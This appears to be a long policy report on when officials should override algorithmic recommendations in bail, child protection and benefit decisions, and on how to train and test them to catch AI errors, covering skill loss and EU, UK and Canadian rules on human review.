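An official overrides the system by deciding against its recommendation. If a case has only two possible outcomes, such as granting or refusing a claim, each override either corrects a mistake or creates one. In such cases, overrides therefore make decisions more accurate only if more than half of them are right.

In an invented example, a system recommends an outcome in 1,000 cases and is right in 850. Officials override 150 of its recommendations, correcting 60 mistakes and creating 90 new ones, so accuracy falls from 85% to 82%.

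These officials are fairly good at spotting errors. If they had picked 150 recommendations to override at random, they would have been right only about 22 times. They were right almost three times as often, but their overrides still made the results worse because an accurate system makes few mistakes for them to find.

The threshold changes if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. Suppose wrongly refusing a disability claim does three times as much harm as wrongly granting one. Overriding a refusal then does more good than harm if examiners are right more than a quarter of the time, while overriding a grant does so only if they are right more than three quarters of the time. An agency could reasonably make it easier to override in the claimant's favour.

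When a decision has more than two possible outcomes, such as how many hours of home care someone needs, the official and the system can disagree and both be wrong. The agency then has to compare how close each came to the right answer in the cases where they disagreed.

### Bail judges and the missing outcomes

Agencies can rarely apply this test directly. If a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have missed court or been arrested again. Judging the algorithm only by the people who were free before trial could make it seem better than it is, because judges may have detained the riskiest people it recommended releasing.

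In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) avoided this problem for 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The algorithm gave points for facts such as age and previous convictions, and recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

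The method depends on defendants being assigned to judges almost at random, once the researchers accounted for the time and shift, so that judges saw similar groups of defendants.

1. The researchers took all defendants at or below a particular risk score and worked out each judge's release rate for this group, along with the misconduct rate among those released.
2. A judge who released almost everyone in the group would reveal how the whole group behaved. The researchers drew a line through all the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100%, which gave an estimate for the whole group.
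3. They repeated this for a range of risk scores, to estimate how much misconduct the algorithm would have allowed at different release rates.
4. Finally, they compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. A judge who released 85% of defendants was compared with an algorithm that released the 85% with the lowest scores, so that lenient judges didn't look inaccurate just because they released more people.

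About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm (with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points), and the other 10% did better. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90/10 split in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released people at random, but the margin of error is about 28 percentage points. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among people the judges released, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone. If these figures are exact, the judges detained people who were slightly less risky than those they released. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, but there is little sign that the judges were detaining the riskier people.

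Judges may have had other aims, such as preventing violence even if more people missed court, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis with each kind of misconduct weighted by its cost to society. They found that 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The results also held for different groups of defendants. But the method measures each judge's decisions as a whole, so a judge who does worse than the algorithm on average may still make some good overrides.

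### What the better judges did differently

The better judges didn't override the algorithm noticeably more or less often than the others, and they didn't clearly differ in years of experience, gender, race or political affiliation. The only clear difference in background was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

Both groups also treated the facts the algorithm used in much the same way. For example, both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release people who were on probation or parole than other people with the same risk score. This looks like double counting, because the score already took probation and parole status into account.

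The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, neither of which predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people for whom court staff had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave less weight to race and more to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay.

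Unrelated cases also affected the weaker judges' decisions. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else, their release rate for other defendants fell by an average of 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate barely changed after such cases. The chart in NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), shows the weaker judges' largest drop, about 12 points, two shifts after the case.

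The better judges' advantage may have come partly from the conditions they ordered, and not only from better predictions about whom to release. They set cash bail less often and were more likely to require supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems, and those conditions may have prevented some misconduct.

### Child protection workers who departed from the score

Evidence from child protection is more favourable to human judgment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had made the county's screening tool calculate some risk scores from wrong data, often recording a zero where a family had a history. The researchers recalculated the scores so they could compare the score each worker saw with the one the tool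 should have shown.

The workers often noticed when a score was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the rest. The investigations suggest they were right. More than half of the investigated families with scores that were too low later received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

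Workers were less good at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. The tool labelled the highest-risk families "mandatory" to investigate, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. They still investigated only 66% of these families. The share was 57% where the fault had caused the label, so workers did resist the false alarms, but only slightly.

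An "error" in this study is a score that differs from what the tool would have calculated with correct data. The workers could look up that data in the county's records. The study is therefore good evidence that people can catch faulty inputs, but it doesn't show that they can predict harm better than a tool that works properly. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had learned the job before the tool arrived, and that people who start with the tool might not do as well.

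The Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills tested whether a working score improves decisions. Over 17 months, teams of about five social workers discussed reports concerning 4,681 children. For a random half of households, the team could consult a score that predicted the risk that a child would go into foster care. The score came with no recommendation, so strictly speaking the workers had nothing to override, but they could decide how much weight to give it.

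Children whose households had a score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. This difference falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.068). A combined measure of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also fell, and that drop is barely significant (p = 0.046).

The teams achieved this without investigating more families or investigating high-scoring children more often. Instead, they seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. The children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm than those that teams without the score passed over. According to meeting notes, teams with the score talked more about who had custody and what had changed in the family. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they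 could focus more on the new allegation, which the score didn't take into account. The benefit was mostly in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

Their finding that the teams beat the score alone is less certain than their finding that the score helped the teams. The law didn't allow a trial of decisions based on the score alone, so they had to estimate how those decisions would have turned out.

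Both studies also looked at race. In Allegheny County, investigation rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children after the county adopted the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that it neither clearly reduced nor worsened disparities. In Colorado, teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk than other children with similar scores. Teams with the score investigated both groups at about the same rate. This change is large, but its true size is very uncertain because only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children.

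### When discretion adds information and when it adds noise

People who defend discretion argue that officials have information the system lacks. The Colorado teams had heard the allegation, and the Allegheny workers could see the correct records. The bail trial in Dane County also supports their view, since the judge alone probably made better decisions than the recommendations would have produced. But that trial covered only one judge, who may have been unusually good.

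The argument against discretion is that officials also know many irrelevant things, and can't always tell what is relevant. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had information the algorithm lacked, and most of them made worse decisions because they used it. Angelova and colleagues also cite a study in which hiring managers who more often overrode a test's recommendations made worse hires. Discretion can add bias as well as noise. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Selective adherence can also add bias.

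Extra information therefore justifies an override only if it is relevant and the official gives it the right weight. This is most likely when the system has left out something that plainly bears on the decision, such as the current allegation, and when officials can look at the underlying records. The mid-Atlantic judges usually decided from a short report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and the algorithm had already used much of the information in that report.

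Officials also have more room to improve on a system's prediction when it is further from the purpose of the decision. In the bail cases, misconduct was the only lawful consideration, and the algorithm was designed to predict it. In Colorado, the score predicted foster care, but the teams had to decide whether an investigation would help. A child with a high score may gain little from another visit if an investigator went last month.

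Deciding as a group might also help. The Colorado teams had to agree unanimously, while each bail judge decided alone. Grimon and Mills found that the score reduced inequality more when teams were larger, but team size was not randomly assigned. The bail and child protection studies differ in too many ways to show which of these conditions, if any, explains their different results.

### Rules and records for overrides

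An agency can begin by telling officials which reasons justify an override. For the examiner deciding the warehouse worker's disability claim, there are four good ones:

- The system used a wrong fact, for example by treating him as a supervisor.
- She has relevant evidence that the system didn't use, such as the missed scan.
- The law requires a different result.
- The system predicted something other than what she has to decide.

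Before the Colorado trial, workers learned from examples of this kind. Under state law, they had to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child had no history and a low score. They also learned not to investigate a new allegation about a high-scoring child if it didn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

The rules should also exclude some reasons for overruling the system. An examiner shouldn't refuse a claim because she caught someone else lying last week, or mark a claimant down again for something the score already includes. To avoid double counting, she needs a list of what goes into the score.

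An examiner who overrides the system should record the fact behind her decision and where she found it. A colleague can check "Scan on page 640 shows nerve damage; not in summary," but not "professional judgment." If many examiners cite the same kind of missing fact, developers should probably add it to the system. Angelova and colleagues similarly suggest improving algorithms with the information that the best judges use. None of these studies tested whether recording a reason makes an override more likely to be right.

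Agreeing with the system should receive as much scrutiny as overriding it. If only overrides require a reason or a supervisor's signature, agreeing takes less effort. It may already be safer for officials, who can blame the software if they follow a bad recommendation. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. She thinks this may be because a recommendation changes the consequences a judge could face for a decision.

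In the invented example, an agency that checked only overrides would miss half of the wrong decisions. The system made 150 mistakes, of which officials corrected 60 and accepted 90. They also created 90 mistakes by overriding the system when it was right. Mistakes are harder to find among agreements, because only about one agreement in nine is wrong, compared with three overrides in five. A supervisor should therefore check a larger share of overrides than of agreements, but should check some of both and ask for the same kind of reason in each. An examiner who agrees with the system could name the page that best supports the result.

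Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges which released defendants went on to commit misconduct, so that they learn which facts matter. But a judge would then hear only about people she should have detained, never about those she should have released, and could easily become too harsh. Benefit examiners have a similar problem because they don't hear about wrongly refused claimants who don't appeal. An agency can correct for this by having experts review a random sample of cases, including refusals, without knowing what the official or the system decided.

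Feedback on one official's overrides takes a long time to become reliable. An examiner who is right in 12 of 20 overrides could easily be right less than half the time in the long run. It would take nearly 200 overrides to have an 80% chance of telling an examiner who is right 60% of the time from one who is right half the time. Angelova and colleagues had hundreds of cases per judge on average and still found most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on. Taking the power to override away from individual officials based on a few months' results would therefore be unfair to many of them.

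### Limiting the number of exceptions

If most overrides make decisions worse, an agency could allow fewer of them. Suppose the officials in the invented example could override only 50 recommendations instead of 150. If they kept the 50 overrides they were surest of and were right in 35, accuracy would rise from 82% to 87%, which is better than the system alone. If their confidence were unrelated to whether they were right, they would be right in about 20, and accuracy would be 84%, which is better than with no limit but worse than with no overrides. A limit is therefore most useful when officials can tell their strong reasons for overriding from their weak ones.

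*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out how a caseworker should use a limited number of exceptions. In the paper's model, a rule gives scarce housing to the most vulnerable household, and the caseworker can sometimes give it to another household that would benefit more. She should make an exception only if the gain is larger than the gain she can expect from saving it for later. For example, suppose she has one exception to use over two weeks. Each week there is an even chance that an exception would help, and when it does, the average gain is 10 points on a welfare scale. Saving the exception for the second week is therefore worth 5 points on average, so she should use it in the first week only for a gain of more than 5.

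How quickly an official should use her exceptions depends on how much their benefits vary. If a few do enormous good, such as moving a family out of immediate danger, she should save her exceptions for those cases. If most do about the same amount of good, she should use them earlier and more routinely.

The model assumes that the caseworker knows exactly how much good each exception would do and never makes things worse, so she would always do best with no limit. The reason for having a limit comes from evidence like the bail study, where people often misjudged the cases.

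A limit on exceptions can also lead officials to treat similar cases differently. Pokharel and colleagues compared caseworkers' decisions in St. Louis homelessness services with a baseline rule they had reconstructed from past decisions. Caseworkers departed from the rule most on Mondays and early in the financial year. Staffing and intake schedules could explain this, but a fixed yearly allowance of exceptions might well produce the same pattern, and a family that applied in the last month could be denied an exception because none were left.

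An agency that wants a limit should therefore apply it only to discretionary exceptions, where the rules leave room for judgment and the facts aren't in dispute. Corrections of wrong facts or misapplied law should never count towards the limit, because an examiner who finds the missed scan on the last day of the year must still be able to use it. Once the limit is reached, the agency could send further exceptions to a second official for approval instead of refusing them.

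## Selecting and training the officials who use the system

Rules on overrides help only if officials can tell which recommendations are wrong, so an agency has to find out who can do this and teach those who can't. A general course on AI covers only part of what they need to learn.

### Three abilities to test separately

An examiner who uses AI well knows the subject, can get useful output from the software, and can judge when that output is likely to be wrong. An examiner may have only some of these abilities. For example, a veteran may know the disability rules well but ask the chatbot questions too vague to get useful answers. A new examiner may write excellent questions but not notice that an answer relies on an outdated rule.

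Even highly trained people need more than knowledge of their subject to use AI well. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic cases, while physicians scored 76% with access to it and 74% without. These overall scores don't show whether the physicians asked poor questions or rejected good answers, and the two problems need different training.

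An agency can measure examiners' knowledge by testing them without AI on cases whose correct answers are known, instead of relying on years of experience. Experience only weakly predicted accuracy among the Los Angeles caseworkers.

To measure skill in working with AI, the agency can have examiners decide similar cases with the software and compare each examiner with colleagues who scored the same without it. The examiners have to write their own questions to the software, because a test that shows everyone the same ready-made answer leaves out much of the skill.

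A test of officials' judgment needs to include some wrong AI recommendations and to measure both how often officials reject the wrong ones and how often they accept the right ones. Counting only the errors they catch can favor the worse examiner. Suppose one examiner rejects 18 of 20 wrong recommendations but also 6 of 20 right ones, while another rejects only 12 of the wrong ones and 1 of the right ones. If each case has two possible outcomes and the software is right 90% of the time, the first examiner would get 72% of real cases right and the second 91.5%.

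Trainers can also ask examiners to predict how often the software will be right on each kind of question. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected AI teammates to perform better on average than human ones, and to vary less across types of problem. An examiner who expects the software to be equally good at everything has little reason to check some outputs more carefully than others.

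### The Central Bank of Ireland trial

Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context*, ran a trial with 143 staff of Ireland's central bank, about 7% of its workforce. Staff chose between two tasks; 76 completed a document task and 67 completed a data task. Everyone first did a shorter task of the same kind without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned some staff to do the main task with a tool built on GPT-4o.

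In the document task, staff answered 12 questions about an insurer's report on its finances and management. The control group worked from a PDF, and the AI group used a chatbot with retrieval. Two experts, who didn't know which staff had used AI, graded each answer from 0 to 4. In the data task, staff had to find 40 figures in an insurer's returns. The control group used a spreadsheet, and the AI group typed questions that the software converted into database searches.

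| Result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Document answers (average score out of 4) | 1.89 | 2.21 |
| Time on document task | 50 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Data answers (right out of 40) | 36.5 | 32.3 |
| Time on data task | 32.5 minutes | 33.5 minutes |

The AI group's answers on the document task were 17% better and took 34% less time, but its answers on the data task were 12% worse. The small difference in time on the data task could be due to chance.

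Results also varied within the document task, between two kinds of question that an examiner with a 1,000-page file has to answer. When staff had to say whether the board's responsibilities were clear, which they could answer from one section of the report, the AI group scored 2.56 and the control group 1.14. When they had to describe the firm's business model, using information from throughout the report, the AI group scored 1.1 and the control group 1.93.

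Some of the AI group's lead came from writing longer answers. A quarter of the control group answered the question about the board with little more than "yes" or "no", which earned 0 or 1, while fewer than 5% of the AI group did. This question accounts for over a third of the overall gap. The AI group's average lead is about 0.22 points on the other 11 questions, compared with 0.32 on all 12.

In the data task, some people left out a key word such as "ratio", so the software answered a different question. Others asked for 12 figures one at a time when one question would have produced them all. Training might well prevent these mistakes, and several participants asked for it. Fitzpatrick and colleagues considered training one group but decided they had too few people to test the effect. Of the 67 people who chose the data task, 49 got everything right on the first test, which left the AI little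 room to help.

Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4o on both tasks. The times are uncertain because staff worked when it suited them and reported their own times, and nobody enforced the 60-minute limit. About a quarter of participants dropped out, which could distort the comparison if different kinds of people left each group.

### Did weaker staff gain the most?

Fitzpatrick and colleagues report that AI helped weaker staff most on the document task. Staff who scored in the bottom half on the first test and then used AI improved from 1.38 to 2.12, while those in the top half who used AI fell from 2.67 to 2.28.

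These changes alone are a poor measure of the AI's effect. Luck affects scores on a four-question test, so people who score low tend to do better next time and people who score high tend to do worse, even if nothing else changes. The main task was also slightly harder. Scores for stronger staff without AI fell even further, from 2.72 to 2.05, so AI probably helped stronger staff too.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues give no such figure for weaker staff without AI, but it can be estimated. If the control group split evenly, its overall average of 1.89 and the stronger half's average of 2.05 imply about 1.73 for the weaker half. On that estimate, weaker staff with AI scored about 0.39 points higher than weaker staff without it. That is only about half of the 0.74 points that weaker staff with AI gained between the tests.

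The same comparison shows a lead of 0.23 points among stronger staff. Weaker staff may have gained more, but with about 19 people in each of the four groups, the difference between 0.39 and 0.23 could easily be due to chance. Nobody tested the weaker staff without AI afterwards, so their higher scores don't show that they became better at reading reports.

### Ability alone and ability with AI

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, measured skill in working with AI separately from the ability to solve problems alone. Their 667 participants, who were not public officials, solved reasoning problems with and without an AI assistant. The researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form:

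**chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))**

Here *e* is a constant, about 2.718. Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and someone whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. Riedl and Weidmann used a more elaborate model with two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. It adjusts for question difficulty, so people don't score higher for ability with AI just because they had easier questions when they used it. If two people do equally well alone but one does better with AI on equally hard questions, that person gets a higher score for ability with AI.

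Solving problems alone and solving them with AI were distinct abilities. GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 29 percentage points, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B raised it by 23. People who were good at solving problems alone still did best overall with AI, but those who were weaker alone gained the most.

People who were better at taking another's perspective did better when working with AI, but no better when working alone. Riedl and Weidmann think this is because users have to work out what information the AI has and adapt what they tell it, which people working alone don't need to do. For example, an examiner might realise that the assistant has been given only the employer's form, and tell it that the claimant loaded trucks. The quality of the AI's replies also varied with moment-to-moment changes in the same person's perspective-taking, so the result probably doesn't just reflect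 differences between people.

The study didn't test whether training in perspective-taking would help. The skill may also be of little use to an examiner who checks finished summaries for errors, because that work involves no conversation. An agency choosing staff would do better to watch candidates work on realistic cases with its own software than to give them a perspective-taking test.

### Evidence from training in government

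Gomes (2026), in *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, argues that lack of training limits governments' adoption of AI more than technology does. He taught a 20-hour course to staff of two internal control offices in Brazil's Federal District. One handles disciplinary cases in the health department, and the other checks contracts and spending in the economic development department. The course covered how LLMs work, their risks, how to write instructions for them, and which platforms to use. Staff used free versions of commercial chatbots loaded with the relevant laws, and they removed personal details from their questions.

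The average time to process a case fell from 17.9 to 14.7 days in the first office and from 34 to 17 days in the second. But neither office had a comparison group, and Gomes became a manager in both as he introduced the method. Both offices also reorganised how documents moved through them at the same time. The first office's caseload also fell by about 10%, from 1,752 to 1,581. The second office's caseload rose, so a lighter workload can't explain its improvement.

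The times run from a case's arrival to its completion, so they include waiting. In the first office, the time for one type of case fell from 17.8 days to 0.8. A drop that large probably came more from shorter queues than from faster writing. Staff also received the training and the chatbots together, so their effects can't be separated. An agency could separate them by giving every office the chatbots but training only a randomly chosen half of the offices.

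Gomes measured speed and volume, not whether decisions were right. According to the first office's report, nobody reported any problems with AI, but staff may not have noticed every error. Gomes designed and taught the course and signed that report, so an independent evaluation would be more convincing.

Australia's evidence is mostly about whether staff found AI useful. In 2024, 218 Australian Treasury staff used Microsoft Copilot over 14 weeks, according to Information Age's *Treasury releases Microsoft Copilot trial results*. The Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative AI (Copilot) in The Treasury* found that 22% of participants used it at least four or five times a week. Almost two thirds found it helpful for basic administrative work, but it was of limited value for complex tasks. The Treasury calculated that moving 13 minutes of a mid-level official's week to more valuable work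 would cover the cost of the licence, but it didn't measure how much time staff saved.

This was part of a wider government trial. Global Government Forum's *Australian government workers save an hour a day* (2024) reports that staff in the trial said they saved about an hour a day. The Digital Transformation Agency, which coordinated the trial, notes that agencies nominated the participants and the software was not assigned at random. Enthusiastic staff may therefore have been overrepresented, and people often misjudge how much time they save.

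Leigh and Wong (2024), in *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector*, registered a more rigorous design. Australian public servants would each do four tasks, two with AI and two without, and senior colleagues would grade the answers. The registration lists no results. The planned sample of 10 to 20 participants could detect only a large effect. Because all participants would receive the same introduction to AI, the trial could measure the effect of the tools but not of training.

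### Teaching people to find errors

Most of this training teaches staff how to use a tool, including which tasks suit it, how to give it enough context and what information they mustn't enter. To find its errors, staff also need practice comparing its output with the evidence. An examiner has to learn to open the linked page to check that it supports the claim, check the date of the rule, and look for any doctor mentioned in the file but missing from the summary.

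General knowledge of AI may not be enough. Sánchez cites a trial in which physicians with training in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice, though they may have resisted it better than untrained colleagues would have. Similarly, the warning in the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues made people check more, but partly in the wrong places.

Practice also needs feedback. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that people learn which sources are reliable when they find out the right answer after each case. It suggests the disappointing results in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues may be partly due to how researchers set up such experiments. Officials rarely get such feedback at work, so training may be one of the few places they can get it quickly.

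### Loss of skill through disuse

An examiner who stops reading medical files may gradually get worse at reading them, and then miss errors in the AI's summaries. A new examiner who has always had summaries may never learn to read the files well. Researchers have studied the first problem mainly in medicine and the second mainly in programming and education.

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, sometimes using AI that marks possible growths on the screen. A Polish study found that after doctors began using AI routinely, the share of examinations without AI in which they detected adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was a before-and-after comparison, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*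 (2025) that other factors might have influenced the result.

A more recent Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use, and measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

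| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Their rate afterwards looks higher than before, but the difference almost disappears after adjusting for which doctors did the examinations, as three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the last phase. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed, but the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. The trial does make a general loss as large as the Polish one look less likely, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

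Some trainees may learn from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors, using past records.

A randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin found that AI can get in the way of learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that 52 software developers did a learning task with or without AI. Those who used AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it, and they hadn't finished the task significantly faster. Scores were lowest among people who had handed the work over to the AI, but they had chosen to work this way, so delegating may not have caused their low scores.

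*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of 55 programming students, found a similar pattern. Students with AI finished the third task in about half the time the others took (5.9 minutes against 11.4). Right after the session, 48% of the students with AI could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of the others. An examiner who can't remember a draft she signed would struggle to explain it at an appeal.

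What people ask AI to do seems to affect how well they later work without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Those who had used an AI assistant did better on an unaided test and kept most of the gain a week later. The gain was concentrated among those who had asked it to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help made people worse at working alone, mainly those who asked for solutions instead of hints. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the type of use may not have caused these differences, but the pattern is consistent enough for trainers to encourage new officials to ask for explanations first.

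These studies don't show how much skill public officials lose. The Irish, Brazilian and Australian evaluations don't either, because they didn't test staff without AI after a long period of using it. A doctor doing a colonoscopy still watches the whole video while the AI marks parts of it. An examiner who reads a summary instead of the file gives up much more of the practice, so she may lose more skill than the doctor.

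### Regular practice without AI

One precaution is to have officials decide some cases without AI. The cost depends on how many cases they do this way and how much longer each one takes:

**extra working time = share of cases without AI × (time without AI ÷ time with AI − 1)**

At the speeds reported for the Irish document task, doing one task in 20 without AI would add about 2.6% to officials' working time. Practising on old files would add more time, because it produces no new decisions. One 50-minute practice file for every 20 live tasks would add about 7.6%.

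If AI makes decisions more accurate, officials who decide claims without it put those claimants at a disadvantage. An examiner could instead decide the claim herself and then compare her result with the software's before the decision takes effect. This protects the claimant, gives the examiner immediate feedback and lets the agency see whether her unaided work is getting worse, but it takes extra time whenever the two results differ.

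None of the studies above tested whether occasional unaided cases preserve skill, so it is unclear how much practice officials need. An agency could begin by having officials handle about one case in 20 without the system, and increase that share if their unaided scores fall. Practice should concentrate on the skills officials need to catch errors, such as finding evidence in a disorganised file. Officials have less reason to practise adding up benefit payments by hand if tested software does it reliably.

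### A training sequence

The following sequence combines these findings. No trial has tested it as a whole, so an agency should compare staff who complete it with staff who receive ordinary training.

Examiners first decide a set of cases with known answers without AI, to establish a baseline. Those who can't yet do the job should learn it before they get the software, because they would have little basis for noticing its mistakes. Results with AI can't replace this step. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people did better with AI than they did afterwards without it.

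**2. Practice with known AI errors.** Examiners then use the software on new cases, some of which include mistakes it has made before. For a disability claim, these should include a wrong job title, an outdated rule, a citation that doesn't support the answer and a missing scan. Many of the outputs should be correct, or examiners will learn to reject everything.

After each practice case, the trainer tells the examiner whether her decision was right and points her to the page that shows why. The trainer should also tell her when she has rejected a correct output. If she keeps missing one kind of error, her next practice cases should contain more of it.

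**4. The agency ties the pass mark to the task.** It starts from the accuracy it needs in final decisions and calculates what examiners must achieve. Suppose the software is right in 90% of cases, each case has two possible outcomes, and the agency wants 94% of final decisions to be right.

| Correct recommendations the examiner accepts | Wrong recommendations she must catch |
|---|---|
| 99% | 49% |
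| 97% | 67% |
| 95% | 85% |

An examiner who accepts only 93% of correct recommendations can't reach the target even if she catches every error. The pass mark should be stricter for errors that would wrongly deny someone a benefit. Passing the test on medical summaries shouldn't automatically qualify an examiner to review draft refusals.

A short test measures an examiner's skill only roughly. If a test contains 20 wrong recommendations and examiners must catch 13 to pass, about a third of those who would catch 67% in the long run will fail, and about one in eight of those who would catch only half will pass. An agency should therefore let examiners practise and retake the test before judging them, and use longer tests where mistakes would do serious harm. Examiners who still do better without the software can keep deciding cases without it.

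## Giving the reviewing official a job that can be done

An examiner who passes every skills test can still fail to correct errors if she has too little time, can't open the case file, or gets into trouble for disagreeing with the software. Several laws require human review of automated decisions about people but leave most of these working conditions to the agency.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's main human review requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for benefits. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) cites the European Commission's view that a system stays high-risk even when a person is involved in its use, so an agency can't avoid the label by having an official make the final decision. This is stricter than the US test, which lets an agency argue that the official, not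 the software, was the "principal basis" for a decision. But the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The European Commission's *Article 14* (an online copy of the law as amended up to July 2026) requires the company that provides a system to design it so that reviewers can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The company must also enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the agency to assign reviewing to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need.

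*Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticises this division of duties. The provider has to make reviewers aware of automation bias, but the bias arises in the agency's offices, where the provider can't reduce anyone's caseload. It can put a warning on the screen, but in the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, such a warning didn't lead people to choose better applicants.

Article 4 covers staff who use any AI system, high-risk or not. It originally required organisations to ensure that these staff knew enough about AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty in July 2026. Organisations now have to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An agency could probably comply by offering a suitable course, even if some staff learned little from it. Article 26 will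 be stricter, because it requires the people who review high-risk systems to be competent.

The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Under the AI Act alone, a benefits agency with an existing risk score could therefore wait almost four more years before giving its reviewers the competence, authority and support that Article 26 describes.

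### Data protection law and who made the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions authorised by a law that protects the person's interests. The word "solely" seems to let agencies avoid the rule easily by having an official sign each decision, since the signature would make it partly human.

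The Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA scored how likely people were to repay a loan and gave the scores to lenders, who decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a benefits agency's risk score might count as an automated decision if examiners nearly always follow it. But SCHUFA and the lenders were separate organisations, so a court could treat a score differently if the same agency calculates and uses it.

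Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test has to consider how far the decision came from profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can specify by regulation what does and doesn't count as meaningful.

The Act also made it easier to automate decisions with significant effects. An organisation can generally do so if it informs the person affected, lets them comment on and contest the decision, and provides human intervention on request. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so they would cover most disability claims.

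### How Canada and the US compare

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers software that assists federal officials as well as software that replaces them. Departments rate each system at one of four levels according to its likely impact, and at the two highest levels a person has to make the final decision. Departments must also train staff to review, explain and oversee the system.

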